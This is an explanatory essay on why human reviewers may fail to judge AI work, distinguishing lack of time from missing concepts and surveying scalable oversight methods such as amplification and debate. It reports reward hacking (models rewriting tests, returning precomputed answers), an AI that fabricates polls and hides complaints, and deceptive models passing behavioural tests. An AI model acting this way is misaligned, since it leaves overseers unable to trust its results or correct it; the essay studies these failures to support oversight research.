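# Conceptual and time-limited barriers to human evaluation of AI work

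## Why human review of AI results might fail

In human evaluation of AI work, people decide whether an AI system's output is correct, useful or harmful. Developers depend on it when they train a system, test it before release and monitor it in use. Evaluation gets harder as the systems improve, because they produce longer and more complicated work, such as contracts, large programs and mathematical proofs that specialists have trouble reading.

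An evaluator, the person or group who must judge the work, can fail for two reasons. They may face a time-limited barrier, where they understand every idea in the work but lack the hours, tools or help to go through all of it. Or they may face a conceptual barrier, where the work depends on an idea they do not have, so more time spent with the ideas they already have would not help.

The distinction matters for a long-running dispute about AI safety. Some theorists expect that a powerful system pursuing a stated goal will produce results that fit the goal's wording but that people would hate. Sceptics answer that people would notice such results and train the system not to produce them. Who is right depends a good deal on what people can judge.

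### How a stated goal goes wrong

The philosopher Nick Bostrom named the problem "perverse instantiation" in the 2014 book *Superintelligence*. *Perverse instantiation*, an Effective Altruism Forum wiki entry, defines the term as any case in which an AI system satisfies its goals in ways contrary to its programmers' intentions. In one of Bostrom's examples, repeated in *Augmented Utilitarianism for AGI Safety* (2019), a system with the goal "Make us smile" paralyses human faces into permanent smiles.

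*Edge instantiation*, an article on the AI safety research site Alignment Forum, gives the example of an artificial agent told to fill a cauldron. The person giving the instruction has about four buckets of water in mind, but the agent's score keeps rising with the amount of water. Since 4,000 buckets score higher than four, the agent floods the workplace. The obvious fix is to forbid the agent to move more than 50 kilograms of material. The agent then builds other machines to bring the water, and moves less than 50 kilograms itself in the process.

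Suppose the person now removes the reward for extra water by setting the score to 1 if the cauldron holds at least four buckets and 0 otherwise. An agent that maximises its expected score will still choose the action most likely to leave the cauldron full. Pouring in four buckets might give a 99.9% chance, since something could always remove the water, while a crowd of machines that refill the cauldron again and again raises the chance to 99.99%. The agent therefore chooses the machines, which again cause a flood.

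The article credits the computer scientist Stuart Russell with the general point that if a score depends on only some features of an outcome, maximising it tends to push the other features, such as how dry the floor is, to extreme values. Forbidding one extreme plan is of limited help, because the highest-scoring plan that remains is likely to be extreme in some other way.

All this depends heavily on the word "maximise". Grace (2022) points out in *Counterarguments to the basic AI x-risk case* that true maximisation is computationally intractable, so every real system does something weaker. A system that only tends to fill cauldrons might never look for strange ways to do it. This seems a good reason to doubt the most extreme scenarios, but milder versions do not need a perfect maximiser. OpenAI's *Faulty reward functions* describes a boat-racing game that awards points for hitting targets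 along the route and none for progress around the course. The developers had assumed that the score would reflect the aim of finishing the race, but the system learned to circle one area and hit the same targets indefinitely. Schneier on Security's *AIs as Modern Genies* gives an office example, in which an insurance agent that has to clear a backlog of claims denies them all.

### The objection that people would notice

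Sceptics argue that perverse outcomes, such as a flooded workplace or a boat going round in circles, would be hard to overlook, so reviewers would mark them down during training and the system would learn to avoid them. *AI Risk Skepticism* (2021), a survey of such positions, includes the view that a superintelligent system's behaviour "would be correctable in time". It also quotes a complaint that the engineers in these stories must be extremely talented to build such a machine, yet extremely careless to leave out the obvious safeguards.

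*AI as Normal Technology*, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute, bases a version of this objection on how organisations adopt AI. It gives the example of a robot told to "get paperclips from the store as quickly as possible". A robot that took this literally might ignore traffic laws or attempt theft, and its owners would shut it down and redesign it. Organisations hand consequential decisions to a system only after it has performed reliably in less critical settings, where an over-literal system would fail. On this account, nobody has to foresee a disaster, because someone would notice a smaller failure first.

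Grace gives a reason to expect the correction to last. A person writing a list of human values from memory might leave out "boredom", much as a child drawing a face may forget the nose, but systems that learn faces from examples almost never leave out the nose. If an AI system learned human values about that well, the remaining differences might be small enough to tolerate. Grace makes an exception for a system that understands its situation and only pretends to have the values it was meant to learn.

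Some evidence suggests that human reviewers can still catch AI systems cheating. *Recent Frontier Models Are Reward Hacking* (METR, 2025) describes models of that year raising their scores on programming tasks without doing the tasks. Some rewrote the tests. One found the correct answer that the scoring code had already computed and returned it as its own work. METR, which evaluates AI systems, thought this "relatively benign (if annoying)" because it was so blatant. The models often spelled out their strategy, and the resulting programs usually failed in ways that a glance at the code would reveal. But METR did not conclude that review would go on working, because of how training uses reviewers' verdicts.

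### How a verdict becomes behaviour

Developers have no formula for a good answer, so they use human judgments instead. The standard method is reinforcement learning from human feedback, which *Open Problems and Fundamental Limitations of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Casper, Davies et al., 2023) breaks into three steps. People look at samples of a model's output and record, for instance, which of two answers they prefer. A second model, the reward model, learns to predict those preferences. The developers then adjust the first model to raise the average score its outputs get from the reward model. This calculation doesn't include the outputs' actual quality. If a reviewer approves both a sound proof and a faulty one, the two get the same label in the data, and training makes the model produce more of both kinds.

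Casper and colleagues cite a robotic hand that was supposed to learn to grasp an object. The raters saw only a flat image of the three-dimensional scene and could not tell whether the hand was moving towards the object or just blocking their view of it, so the hand learned to block their view instead. More careful raters looking at the same image would presumably have made the same mistake.

Developers now also let AI judges give many of the verdicts, but according to Shi, Christ and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety*, oversight still "bottoms out in human judgement", and the errors that people make under time pressure end up in the trained system. Experiments with AI judges can also show where approval diverges from quality, because the experimenters often know the right answers. In *Reinforcement Learning from Meta-Evaluation* (2026), a model learned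 from an AI evaluator's replies to questions about its solutions. When training continued long after accuracy had levelled off, accuracy fell sharply while the reward kept rising, because the model had learned to get a "Yes" for wrong solutions. *OPD Before RL* (2026) reports a cruder version of this problem. Its baseline model increasingly claimed that its answers satisfied the marking criteria, even where the requested derivation was missing, and the AI judge could give such answers high marks.

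The two experiments do not show whether people are harder or easier to fool than these judges. In the meta-evaluation study, giving the evaluator the true answers to as few as 1% of the problems prevented the collapse. This is encouraging, but it required someone to know those answers.

### What reviewers can correct

The main reply to the sceptic is that reviewers can correct only what they can judge, and they reward the failures they miss. METR warns that developers who eliminated all the cheating they could detect should not necessarily feel reassured, because the pressure that removes detectable cheating also favours cheating that is harder to detect. A commenter in the forum discussion *On the lethality of biased human reward ratings* worries about a world in which all the metrics look great but the underlying reality is "awful or hollow".

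A flaw may also show no sign during early tests. *Edge instantiation* describes a hypothetical system that has learned to value human smiles. While the system is weak, it can get smiles only by making people happy, so it passes every early test without deceiving anyone. Stranger ways of getting smiles become available later, when it is more capable. The Knight First Amendment Institute treats the related problem of deceptive systems as a matter for engineering, and notes that better AI also improves the detection of deception. That may well be true, but it leaves open whether the people reviewing the results can tell a good one from a bad one.

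Human reviewers sometimes cannot catch an AI's errors, even in ordinary material. Casper and colleagues cite an experiment in which people with unlimited time checked a model's summaries of passages and missed over half of the critical errors. Shi and colleagues collected judgements from 416 raters on 3,957 questions relevant to AI oversight, and took the most common answer among three raters as the human verdict. Without assistance, these groups were right 62.5% of the time overall, but only 36.7% of the time on questions that a particular AI model got wrong. When that model supplied candidate answers with short justifications, accuracy on those questions fell to 20.6%, although overall accuracy hardly changed. The raters came from an online pool, and the comparison is observational, so it does not show that the assistance caused the drop. It does suggest that AI assistance can make people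 worse at catching the AI's errors.

Reviewers can also reject good work. Manheim, in *We Can't Always Measure Superhuman Capability*, imagines testing chess programs by having grandmasters grade their moves. This would have worked in 1970 but would have started to fail by the late 1990s, because the moves grandmasters favoured were not always the ones that won games. Similarly, if a medical system recommended a better treatment than its doctors knew of, they might reject the advice and have no way of telling that it was good. If the system were trained on their verdicts, it would learn to prescribe as they do.

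### Output, reasoning and consequences

People can find out which of two chess programs is stronger by having them play each other, without judging the moves themselves. So it matters whether a reviewer looks at an AI's output, the reasoning that produced it, or what happens when someone acts on it.

*An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025), a research plan from Google DeepMind, describes a scenario in which an AI system helps to plan a new city. The system gives every neighbourhood the same layout, which it considers optimal, then fabricates polls that show popular support and hides the complaints. It is aware that most people would dislike the plan, but calculates that they would agree "if they knew better". A planner who examined the map would see a tidy layout, while one with access to the system's reasoning would discover the false polls. The consequences would also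 expose the mistake, but only after the city had been built.

Consequences are most useful as evidence when they appear quickly and people can undo them, as in a game or a trial run of a program. In cities and medical treatments, they tend to appear more slowly and are harder to undo. The AI safety theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky goes further and claims that people cannot establish that a powerful system's outputs would have good consequences by inspecting them.

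*One Faithful Pass Over the Cuckoo's Nest* (2026) argues that training selects a deceptive model for producing exactly the outputs that earn reward, so by hypothesis the model would pass any behavioural test. Catching it would require examining the reasoning or internal representations that drive its choices. Under the standard Google DeepMind's plan sets for this kind of review, feedback on an output should be as good as a person could give if they understood all of the system's reasons for it and had unlimited ability to reflect. Google DeepMind concedes that some of those reasons may rest on concepts with no succinct description in ordinary language.

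Mathematical proofs are the clearest case for reviewing only the output, since a proof is valid or invalid however it was produced, but reviewers can still fall behind. In October 2026, OpenAI released 722 AI-written manuscripts at once, with full or partial solutions to 372 open problems. DeMillo and Lipton (2026) raise two objections in *The Industrialization of Noise*. The first is about time, since human attention is limited and cannot keep up with so many manuscripts. The second is that the release separates solving a problem from understanding it, which more readers would not automatically fix.

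### What help would have to supply

Scalable oversight methods help people supervise work they could not judge unaided. Most of these methods use AI assistance. In debate, two AI systems argue for opposite answers and a weaker judge picks the winner. In amplification, a person answers a hard question by splitting it into smaller ones that AI assistants answer.

Google DeepMind's plan uses the example of a legal contract several thousand pages long to illustrate the hope behind debate. Even expert lawyers would need a very long time to verify that the contract does what the client wanted. A second AI system, trained to find flaws, could point to a few lines, and a lawyer could quickly judge whether they contain one. This works because the lawyer already knows what a flaw in a contract looks like. If recognizing the flaw required an idea that no lawyer had, the lawyer would see nothing wrong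 even when the system pointed to the right lines.

Casper and colleagues made a similar distinction in 2023. They class mistakes from limited time, attention or care as tractable within human-feedback training, and the inability to evaluate difficult tasks as a fundamental limitation of the method. But their "difficult" tasks include some that a person could judge after extensive research, so difficulty alone does not show whether the barrier is time or concepts. When people fail to judge a piece of AI work, one has to ask which of the two they lacked and whether anything can supply it.

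## Missing time and missing concepts defined

A claim that people can't judge a piece of work is incomplete unless it specifies who is evaluating the work, what question they have to answer about it, and how much time and help they have. A lawyer might not understand a proof in number theory that a number theorist could check in an afternoon. The same number theorist might confirm that every step follows and still have no idea whether the result matters to cryptography. *Solving the Black Box Problem* (2019) similarly argues that computing systems are opaque only relative to a particular agent.

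A time-limited barrier exists if the evaluator can't answer the question reliably in the time available, but could with more time and the concepts they already have. A conceptual barrier exists if no amount of extra time would be enough without a new concept. If the evaluator is a group, one member with the concept may be enough, provided the others can rely on that member's judgement.

### The fixed-concepts test

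These definitions suggest testing whether an evaluator's verdicts become more accurate when they have more time but their concepts stay fixed. If so, at least part of the barrier was a lack of time; otherwise, the evaluator may be missing a concept.

It is hard to give real people more time while holding their concepts fixed. Someone who has a year to review a paper in an unfamiliar field will sensibly start with a textbook, so a better verdict at the end wouldn't show that they had only needed time. It could show that only if they had spent the extra hours on the paper itself.

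People who have time also don't always use it. In the experiment that Casper and colleagues cite, people missed errors in a model's summaries despite having unlimited time. They presumably knew what it means for a summary to contradict a passage, so poor attention seems a likelier explanation than missing concepts. A useful follow-up is to point at the suspected error without explaining it, as an assistant might do with a long contract, and see whether the person then recognises the problem.

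### The air conditioner and the chimpanzee

Yudkowsky illustrates a conceptual barrier with the problem of cooling a house. A person from the 10th century would understand the problem and could offer sensible solutions, such as living somewhere colder or diverting a stream through the living room, but they would not think of an air conditioner. Even given an exact blueprint of one, they would have no reason to expect it to cool anything.

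An air conditioner compresses a gas, which heats it, and lets it release that heat outdoors. The gas then expands and becomes cold enough to absorb heat from the room. To understand why the blueprint works, the 10th-century reader would have to learn how pressure relates to temperature and how electricity can drive the compressor's motor. Another year alone with the blueprint wouldn't teach them either of these, and they could copy it perfectly without knowing what the machine was for.

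*Cognitive uncontainability*, an article on the AI alignment reference site Arbital, calls this situation "strong cognitive uncontainability". An agent has this property, relative to some observers, if it knows facts that they don't and can use those facts to form plans that they wouldn't recognise in advance as successful. This is stronger than being hard to predict. Nobody could predict every move of the chess computer Deep Blue without playing at least as well as it did, but its opponents knew all the rules and could learn what a move achieved through further analysis. The article adds that even an agent less capable than people might surprise them by searching among options that they handle badly.

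The barrier applies when the 10th-century reader has to judge in advance, from a blueprint alone, whether the machine will cool the house. If someone built the machine and switched it on, the reader would feel the cold air and know that it worked.

The reader in this example lacks both facts and concepts. They could understand, and perhaps test, the claim that squeezing air makes it hotter. The part about electricity is harder to explain in words they already know. An assistant can supply a missing fact in a sentence, but teaching a missing concept may take a course of study.

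How often AI work would put people in this position depends on the domain. Nobody will find a surprising strategy for noughts and crosses, because the game is small enough to search completely. Chemistry is far bigger, but people know its rules well enough to be confident that ordinary chemical reactions will not turn lead into gold. Surprises seem more likely in human psychology, since people understand it poorly and keep discovering new ways to influence one another. People today are probably missing some concepts, since people in the 10th century were missing large parts of physics and it would be odd if this generation were the first to be missing nothing, but a gap in physics need not matter to someone reviewing a contract.

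The medieval reader has a learnable concept gap, which teaching can close. A chimpanzee in front of an air conditioner can feel that the room is cool, but its mind is too limited to understand why, whatever it is taught. Philosophers call this cognitive closure, and they disagree about whether people ever face it.

### Too many steps to follow

Philosophers of science developed a related pair of terms for computer simulations. In *The philosophical novelty of computer simulation methods*, Humphreys (2009) calls a process "epistemically opaque" to an agent X at a time t if X does not know, at t, all of its epistemically relevant elements. The process is "essentially" epistemically opaque to X if X's nature makes it impossible for X to know them all. San Pedro explains in *Degrees of Epistemic Opacity* that ordinary opacity depends on what an agent knows, which can change, while essential opacity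 depends on the agent's capacities, which San Pedro assumes are fixed.

The distinction between ordinary and essential opacity doesn't line up with the distinction between missing time and missing concepts. Humphreys counts most simulations as essentially opaque because their computations are too fast and complex for any person or group to follow in practice. But each step may be no harder than an addition, so a person who could live long enough would need no new concept to check them. This barrier is therefore time-limited, even though no human lifetime is long enough to overcome it. A student who hasn't yet learned what a pressure gradient is lacks a concept, but a weather model is opaque to that student only in the ordinary sense.

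Opacity can also remain after someone has followed the steps. *Black Boxes in Black Hole Imaging* (Doboszewski and Elder, 2026) contrasts Humphreys's account with that of the philosopher Eric Winsberg. On Winsberg's account, a climate model is opaque when its makers don't fully understand why it succeeds at some things and fails at others. They might not be able to work this out even from a complete record of the model's arithmetic.

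Machine learning gives a clearer case of missing concepts. Humphreys later wrote about the representations that neural networks construct, and Ratti (2026), in *Epistemic Control and the Normativity of Machine Learning-Based Science*, illustrates the problem with psychiatry. When psychiatrists help choose which features of a brain scan a program should use, they pick ones that mean something in their field, such as cortical thickness. When a network builds its own features, a psychiatrist may be unable to tell what they represent or whether they are medically relevant. Spending more time studying the network's calculations would not settle this. Ratti thinks Humphreys is too pessimistic about the consequences, since scientists keep control over other parts of the work.

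### Working it out by hand

Whether a barrier is time-limited depends on what an evaluator could judge with more time, and in one sense they could judge everything. Any computation that finishes consists of a finite number of simple steps, which a person with enough paper, patience and years could carry out. If a program judged AI work as well as an ideal expert would, someone could execute it by hand and write down its verdict. In this sense, every barrier that such a program could overcome is only a lack of time, even for the 10th-century reader.

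Some definitions in the literature are open to this objection. Durán and Formanek (2019), in *Grounds for trust*, call a justification surveyable if it is "finite in length and checkable in finite time". Taken literally, that covers every finite computation, however long. Beisbart (2021), in *Opacity thought through*, interprets the idea more strictly, as checking by hand, and connects it with the four-colour theorem. The theorem states that any flat map can be coloured with four colours so that neighbouring regions differ. Its proof required a computer to check more than 1,000 configurations, which no person could do in a reasonable time.

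The word "reasonable" implies a time limit, which is one way to answer the objection. An ordinary processor can perform a billion simple operations in about a second. A person doing one per second without sleeping would need almost 32 years. Humphreys calls it a "philosophical fantasy" to dismiss such limits by saying that people could do the work in principle. Scientists run simulations partly to make predictions, and a weather forecast is useless if it arrives after the weather it predicts. Humphreys does accept arguments about what is possible in principle when they aim to show that some knowledge is impossible. It is also not always obvious in advance what people can work out by hand. For example, researchers did so with the first versions of Conway's Game of Life, a simple simulation of cells on a grid.

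The other answer is to require understanding. Suppose the 10th-century reader receives a thick book of arithmetic instructions that happens to simulate the air conditioner, and after many years arrives at the number 18. They would not know that 18 is a temperature or have any reason to think that the instructions describe how air behaves, so they would have produced a correct answer without being able to judge anything. Beisbart would still call the method opaque, because on this account a method is opaque to the degree that people find it difficult to know and understand why its outcomes arise.

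Whether an evaluator has to understand the work depends on the question. Checking that a formal proof is valid only requires following rules, which is why a computer can do it. But nobody has a complete set of rules for judging whether people would want to live in a city that an AI system has designed, so someone has to understand the plan. For questions like that, a verdict should count in the fixed-concepts test only if the evaluator reached it through concepts they grasp. A budget is still necessary, because a barrier that would take 10,000 years to overcome is permanent in practice.

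### Concepts made from other concepts

A second difficulty comes from the way people introduce new concepts. Mathematicians usually define them using old ones. For example, a prime number is a whole number greater than 1 that is divisible only by 1 and itself. If every missing concept had a definition like this, an evaluator could replace the unfamiliar word with familiar ones, and the conceptual barrier would just mean having more to read.

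Replacing unfamiliar terms with their definitions could make a result very long to read. Suppose a result contains one unfamiliar term, which is defined using five other terms, each of which is defined using five more, and so on through ten layers, until the evaluator knows every term. Fully expanded, the original term becomes 5^10 = 9,765,625 basic terms. Reading them once, at one term a second for eight hours a day, would take about 11 months. It's hard to imagine anyone understanding the result at the end.

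Yet there might be little to learn. If each of the nine layers below the top term contains five terms, and every definition uses all five terms from the layer below, the whole structure has only 46 definitions. A student could learn them in order from the bottom up, never handling more than five terms at once. Most of the difficulty disappears once the student can treat each defined term as a unit.

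In principle this is a lack of time rather than a lack of concepts, because the evaluator's existing vocabulary can express everything in the result. But the unfolded version is useless to a person, so in practice the evaluator needs to learn the definitions. It seems best to count such a case as a learnable concept gap whenever the unfolded version exceeds the budget. A weakness of the distinction is that two people could agree on the facts and disagree about the label, although they would still agree that the remedy is teaching.

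Even people who understand every part of an idea can fail to combine the parts. Zhao, Lucas and Bramley (2023), in *A model of conceptual bootstrapping in human cognition*, showed people animations in which a "magic egg" with stripes and spots touched a stick and changed its number of segments. In the two experiments that compared the order of examples, the hidden rule was to multiply the number of segments by one of the egg's features and subtract the other. Some participants first saw three easy examples, which involved only the multiplying feature, and then three harder ones. Others saw the hard examples first. Everyone ended with the same six examples, but 37.8% of those who started with the easy ones described the rule correctly, compared with 6% of those who started with the hard ones. Many people who started with the hard examples guessed a complicated rule, and half of them later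 kept it or made it more complicated.

Every participant presumably knew how to multiply and subtract, so the difference came from what they had already worked out before they saw the hard examples. Participants had to discover a rule, though, and an evaluator who is given a definition should have an easier job. For oversight, the experiment mainly suggests that the order of an explanation can matter as much as its content.

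### Concepts that resist definition

All of this assumes that the definitions eventually reach terms the evaluator already has. In *Précis of The Origin of Concepts*, the developmental psychologist Susan Carey (2011) argues that the concepts people learn from often aren't the ones in the finished definition. Her example is gold, which a modern chemist might define as the element with atomic number 79. The definition is short, but a young child can't use it, because "element" and "atomic number" are themselves products of chemistry.

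Margolis and Laurence (2011), in *Beyond the building blocks model*, describe the model that Carey opposes, in which people compose every complex concept from simple ones they were born with. If that were true, a person with enough time and the right definitions could acquire any human concept. Like Carey, Margolis and Laurence reject the model, because they think people can also learn new basic concepts that they don't compose from old ones.

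Carey calls her main account of how this happens "Quinian bootstrapping", after the philosopher W. V. O. Quine. The learner first picks up a set of symbols that have little meaning beyond their relations to each other, then gives them meaning through analogies, thought experiments and similar methods. Children, for example, learn to recite "one, two, three" before they know which quantities the words stand for. Margolis and Laurence add the example of the astronomer Johannes Kepler, who began with the vague hypothesis that something in the sun causes the planets to move and ended with the concept of a force coming from the sun. They doubt that bootstrapping is a single process, but agree that it matters for concepts that take formal education or a scientific breakthrough to acquire.

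Some new concepts don't fit alongside the old ones. In *Concept Innateness, Concept Continuity, and Bootstrapping* (2011), a reply to critics, Carey argues that a group of 17th-century experimenters had a different concept of "heat" from the modern one, just as children have a different concept of "heavy". Modern physics separates heat from temperature. According to *After chemistry and electricity, heat*, the chemist Joseph Black recognised in 1760 that different substances have different capacities for heat, so equal weights need different amounts of it to warm by one degree. Nobody could state that discovery using a single concept for both the amount of heat and the degree of hotness. Having only that single concept would also make an air conditioner harder to explain, since it takes heat out of a room that may already be cooler than the street.

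The psychologist Alison Gopnik disputes that learning involves such sharp breaks, arguing in *A unified account of abstract structure and conceptual change* that the same principles of probabilistic learning operate from the start. Carey replies that such accounts mostly explain how learners choose between hypotheses, which already contain concepts. To work out whether the made-up word "blicket" means animal, dog or dalmatian, a child must already have all three concepts. This reply is good but incomplete, because Carey also grants that some forms of probabilistic learning may create new concepts. The dispute is over how people acquire new concepts, and it gives little support to the idea that time alone would be enough for an evaluator.

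The historian and philosopher of science Thomas Kuhn made a comparable claim about adult scientists. In *Commensurability, Comparability, Communicability* (1983), he recalls how he and the philosopher Paul Feyerabend came to call some successive theories "incommensurable". Terms such as "force" and "mass" often change meaning when the theory changes, and both philosophers argued that some terms of one theory then cannot be defined in the other theory's words.

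One reason is that some terms have to be learned together. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Incommensurability of Scientific Theories* explains, Kuhn thought that a student has to learn "force" along with terms such as "mass", by applying the laws that connect them. Another reason is that theories can sort the same objects differently. Ptolemy's astronomy counts the sun as a planet but not the earth, and Copernicus's does the reverse. "Planets orbit the sun" therefore makes no sense in Ptolemy's vocabulary. Adding a definition of Copernicus's category to that vocabulary won't help, because the two categories overlap and neither contains the other. An astronomer has to replace the old concept or keep the two separate.

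Anyone can explain in modern English what Ptolemy meant by a planet, but Kuhn argued that a person who follows the explanation is learning a second language, not translating into their own. As a graduate student in the 1940s, Kuhn found passages of Aristotle's physics nonsensical until he realized that Aristotle's word for "motion" also covered changes such as growth and decay. Kuhn thought historians could understand old science by becoming "bilingual", even where no translation exists.

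People can sometimes compare theories before they reach that point. Sankey (1991) argues in *Incommensurability, Translation and Understanding* that the content of two theories can be compared even when translation between them fails, because their terms may still refer to some of the same things. For example, followers of Ptolemy and Copernicus could both check where Mars was on a given night. Similarly, an evaluator with a concept gap may be able to judge the claims in an AI system's work that use familiar terms.

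Carey and Kuhn give good reasons to think that conceptual barriers exist and that extra time with old concepts won't remove them. In all their cases, people got past the barrier, sometimes after years of study or a change of theory. This is only weak evidence against cognitive closure, because no historian could describe in detail a concept that nobody had ever acquired.

### Four cases

The following table separates the situations an evaluator might be in, though real failures can combine them. A reviewer with a week to check a long proof in an unfamiliar field may lack both the time and the concepts. If so, an extra month would help with only part of the problem.

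| What the evaluator is short of | Type of barrier | Example | Does more time with the same concepts help? | What would remove the barrier |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Time | Time-limited | A lawyer has a week to check a contract of several thousand pages | Yes | A later deadline or more reviewers |
| Tools or help | Time-limited | A person has to check a billion simple calculations by hand | Only over decades | A computer, or an assistant that points to the steps that matter |
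| A concept they could learn | Conceptual: learnable concept gap | A 10th-century reader has the blueprint of an air conditioner | No | Teaching, reading or research |
| A concept they could never learn | Conceptual: cognitive closure | A chimpanzee encounters an air conditioner | No | Nothing, although the evaluator may still notice some of the results |

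## What scalable oversight requires of the human judge

If people fail to judge AI work only because they lack time or help, other AI systems might be able to provide what is missing. Most scalable oversight relies on this idea. But researchers have used the term for two different problems, and a method that solves one may not help with the other.

### How the term changed

*Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei, Olah and colleagues, 2016) uses "scalable oversight" for the problem of feedback that takes too much time or effort to give often. Its example is a robot that cleans an office. The ideal test of the robot's work would be how happy the user is with the result after inspecting it for a few hours, but nobody can spend that long on every training example. The robot therefore has to learn mostly from signals that are easier to check, such as whether there is visible dirt on the floor,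 and it could learn to hide the dirt under a rug. One suggestion in the paper is to give the robot its true score on a small fraction of attempts and let it learn which of the easier signals predict that score.

This is a time-limited barrier. The user knows what a clean office is, and a few hours of inspection would settle the question.

Six years later, *Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models* (Bowman, Hyun and colleagues, 2022) defined the problem as supervising systems that may be better than people at most of what a task requires. This new definition covers both systems that outperform people by reading faster, where the barrier is still time, and systems that do so by using ideas people don't have.

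The 2016 paper was mainly about cost, but later writers often credit it with the newer meaning, as *The Oversight Game* (2025) does. *Understanding and Avoiding AI Failures* (2021) argues that with artificial general intelligence, the purpose of scalable oversight shifts from saving data and labour to keeping people safe, because they may be unable to tell whether the system is deceiving them. The survey *AI Alignment* (2023) lists both the cost of frequent evaluation and the difficulty of evaluating complex behaviour under scalable oversight. Some recent definitions leave people out. *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight* (Engels, 2025) describes a process in which weaker AI systems supervise stronger ones.

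Google DeepMind's plan, *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security*, treats the two problems separately. It uses "amplified oversight" to mean techniques for determining whether an AI system's action is acceptable. Even if those techniques work, applying them to every action would take too many resources, so a less accurate AI judge that requires fewer resources would have to do most of the checking. The rest of this section covers the first task, determining whether an action is acceptable, where a missing concept could matter.

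### Amplification

*Supervising strong learners by amplifying weak experts* (Christiano, Shlegeris and Amodei, 2018) uses the example of choosing between two designs for a city's transit system. People's direct judgements may be poor, and waiting to see how each design performs would take about ten years. So a person asks AI assistants smaller questions, such as which design is more useful, which costs more and what could go wrong with each. The question about cost splits into construction, maintenance and disruption to the city. The person then combines the answers, which includes deciding how much risk is acceptable.

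The assistants have to learn to answer the smaller questions, starting with easy ones. At first their answers are random, so the person can answer only the questions they could have answered alone. The assistants learn to copy the person's answers. They can then handle the easy parts of slightly harder questions, which lets the person answer those questions too. The assistants then learn to produce the combined answers directly, and the process repeats with harder and harder questions. A second model learns to imitate how the person splits questions and combines answers, so the person doesn't have to take part every time.

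If every question splits in two, an answer 20 levels up depends on 2^20 = 1,048,576 small questions at the bottom. Nobody has to go through them all, since at each level the assistant has already learned to answer the questions one level down.

Iterated amplification works only if a person coordinating several copies of an AI assistant does better than one copy alone, even if only slightly. Christiano and colleagues tested it on artificial problems, such as finding the shortest path through a network, and used a simple program instead of a person to split up the problems. They acknowledge that this leaves open whether people can split up interesting real problems.

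### Recursive reward modelling

*Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling* (Leike, Krueger and colleagues, 2018) applies a similar idea to judging finished work. A person first trains a system, A1, on a task whose results they can judge unaided. A1 then helps them judge the work of a more capable system, A2, and A2 helps them judge the work of A3.

Suppose A2 has to write a fantasy novel. Reading every draft would take the person far too long, so assistants summarise the plot, check the grammar and describe how the characters develop. Each of these jobs is easier than writing a novel, and the person can train an assistant for each by looking at its results.

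The list of things to assess has to be complete. If nobody assesses the dialogue, for example, nothing constrains how the novelist system writes it, and the system may make it worse in order to improve something else. Leike and colleagues suggest that one system could propose a list and another could look for omissions. They don't know whether small mistakes by A1 would grow into larger mistakes by the systems it helps to train.

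People might be unable to judge an outcome directly because it consists of machine code, has delayed effects, like introducing a new gene into an ecosystem, or is unfamiliar to humans in some other way. These problems are quite different. A programmer can work through machine code slowly, but the effects of the gene may not exist yet, and understanding an unfamiliar outcome might require a new concept. An assistant that writes summaries is most obviously useful for machine code.

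### Debate

*AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) proposes a version of debate in which two AI systems receive a question and each state an answer. They then take turns making short statements, and a human judge picks as the winner the one that gave the most true and useful information. Developers train both systems to win, often by having a system play against a copy of itself.

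"AI Safety via Debate" gives the example of a debate about where someone should go on holiday. Alice says Alaska, and Bob says Bali, which sounds warmer. Alice replies that the person's passport won't arrive in time for Bali, and Bob answers that an expedited passport takes only two weeks. The debate continues until one side has nothing to say that would change the judge's mind.

The judge hears very few of the considerations that bear on the choice. But two strong debaters would have used a better objection if either had one, so the single line of argument they follow is evidence about all the lines they could have taken. Irving and colleagues compare the judge to an amateur watching two professionals play the board game Go. The amateur can't evaluate the moves but can count the score at the end, and the winner is probably the better player.

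All this depends on the claim that in a debate "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie". Irving and colleagues think this needs testing in each setting, since it might hold for some questions and judges but not others.

### Finding one error in a million steps

An arithmetic example shows how much time debate could save. Suppose Alice and Bob have each worked out the final balance of an account with 1,048,576 entries. Alice says it is £5,000,000 and Bob says it is £4,999,910. A judge who checked one entry a second for eight hours a day would need about 36 days to find out who was right.

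Instead, the judge asks for the balance halfway through, after entry 524,288. Both debaters say £2,310,400. Since they agree at this point but disagree at the end, their calculations must diverge in the second half. The judge asks for the balance after entry 786,432, the middle of that half. Alice says £3,900,090 and Bob says £3,900,000, so the disagreement starts between entries 524,288 and 786,432.

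Each question halves the disputed stretch. Because 1,048,576 is 2^20, 20 questions leave a single entry. That entry is a payment of £45 out of the account, and both debaters say the balance before it was £3,120,050. Alice says the next balance is £3,120,095, while Bob says £3,120,005. The judge subtracts £45 and gets Bob's figure, which shows that Alice added the payment instead of subtracting it.

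Alice could have lied about the earlier balances too, but that would only have moved the disagreement to a different entry. Doubling the length of the account would add only one question.

Irving and colleagues describe a similar procedure for long simulations and prove a more general result. It concerns a judge who works in polynomial time, which means that the number of steps the judge takes grows no faster than some fixed power of the question's length, such as its square or cube. Let H(q, x) = 1 if the judge accepts a piece of evidence x as showing that the answer to question q is yes. A judge who only checks evidence can settle questions of the form

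∃x H(q, x) = 1,

which means that there is some x the judge would accept. These questions make up the class NP. If Bob can reply to Alice's x with a statement y, the question becomes

∃x ∀y H(q, x, y) = 1,

or whether Alice can say something that survives every possible reply. Adding more turns lets the judge settle still harder questions. If the number of turns can grow polynomially with the question's length, debate can decide every problem in PSPACE, the class of problems that a computer can solve with a polynomial amount of memory. Solving such a problem directly might take an exponential number of steps.

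The theorem assumes that both debaters play optimally, which might require far more computing power than any real system has. It also assumes that the judge follows a fixed rule without mistakes, though the rule can differ for each problem. The theorem therefore shows that a suitable judge exists for every problem in PSPACE, but not that any particular person is that judge. Irving and colleagues call the result an analogy and leave open whether people judge well enough, which experiments would have to test.

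The halving procedure also works only for simulations without randomness. If every step involves some randomness, a dishonest debater can choose a long run of outcomes that are almost impossible together, even though no single step would look wrong.

Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2026), in *Debate is efficient with your time*, worked out how little of a debate the judge has to read. Suppose a computation consists of 1,048,576 logic gates, each of which takes two bits and outputs one. Alice writes down the output of every gate, and Bob names one that Alice got wrong. The judge reads 20 bits to find out which gate Bob means, then three more for its two inputs and the output Alice gave. For a computation with s gates, the judge reads at most log₂(s) + 3 bits, which here is 23.

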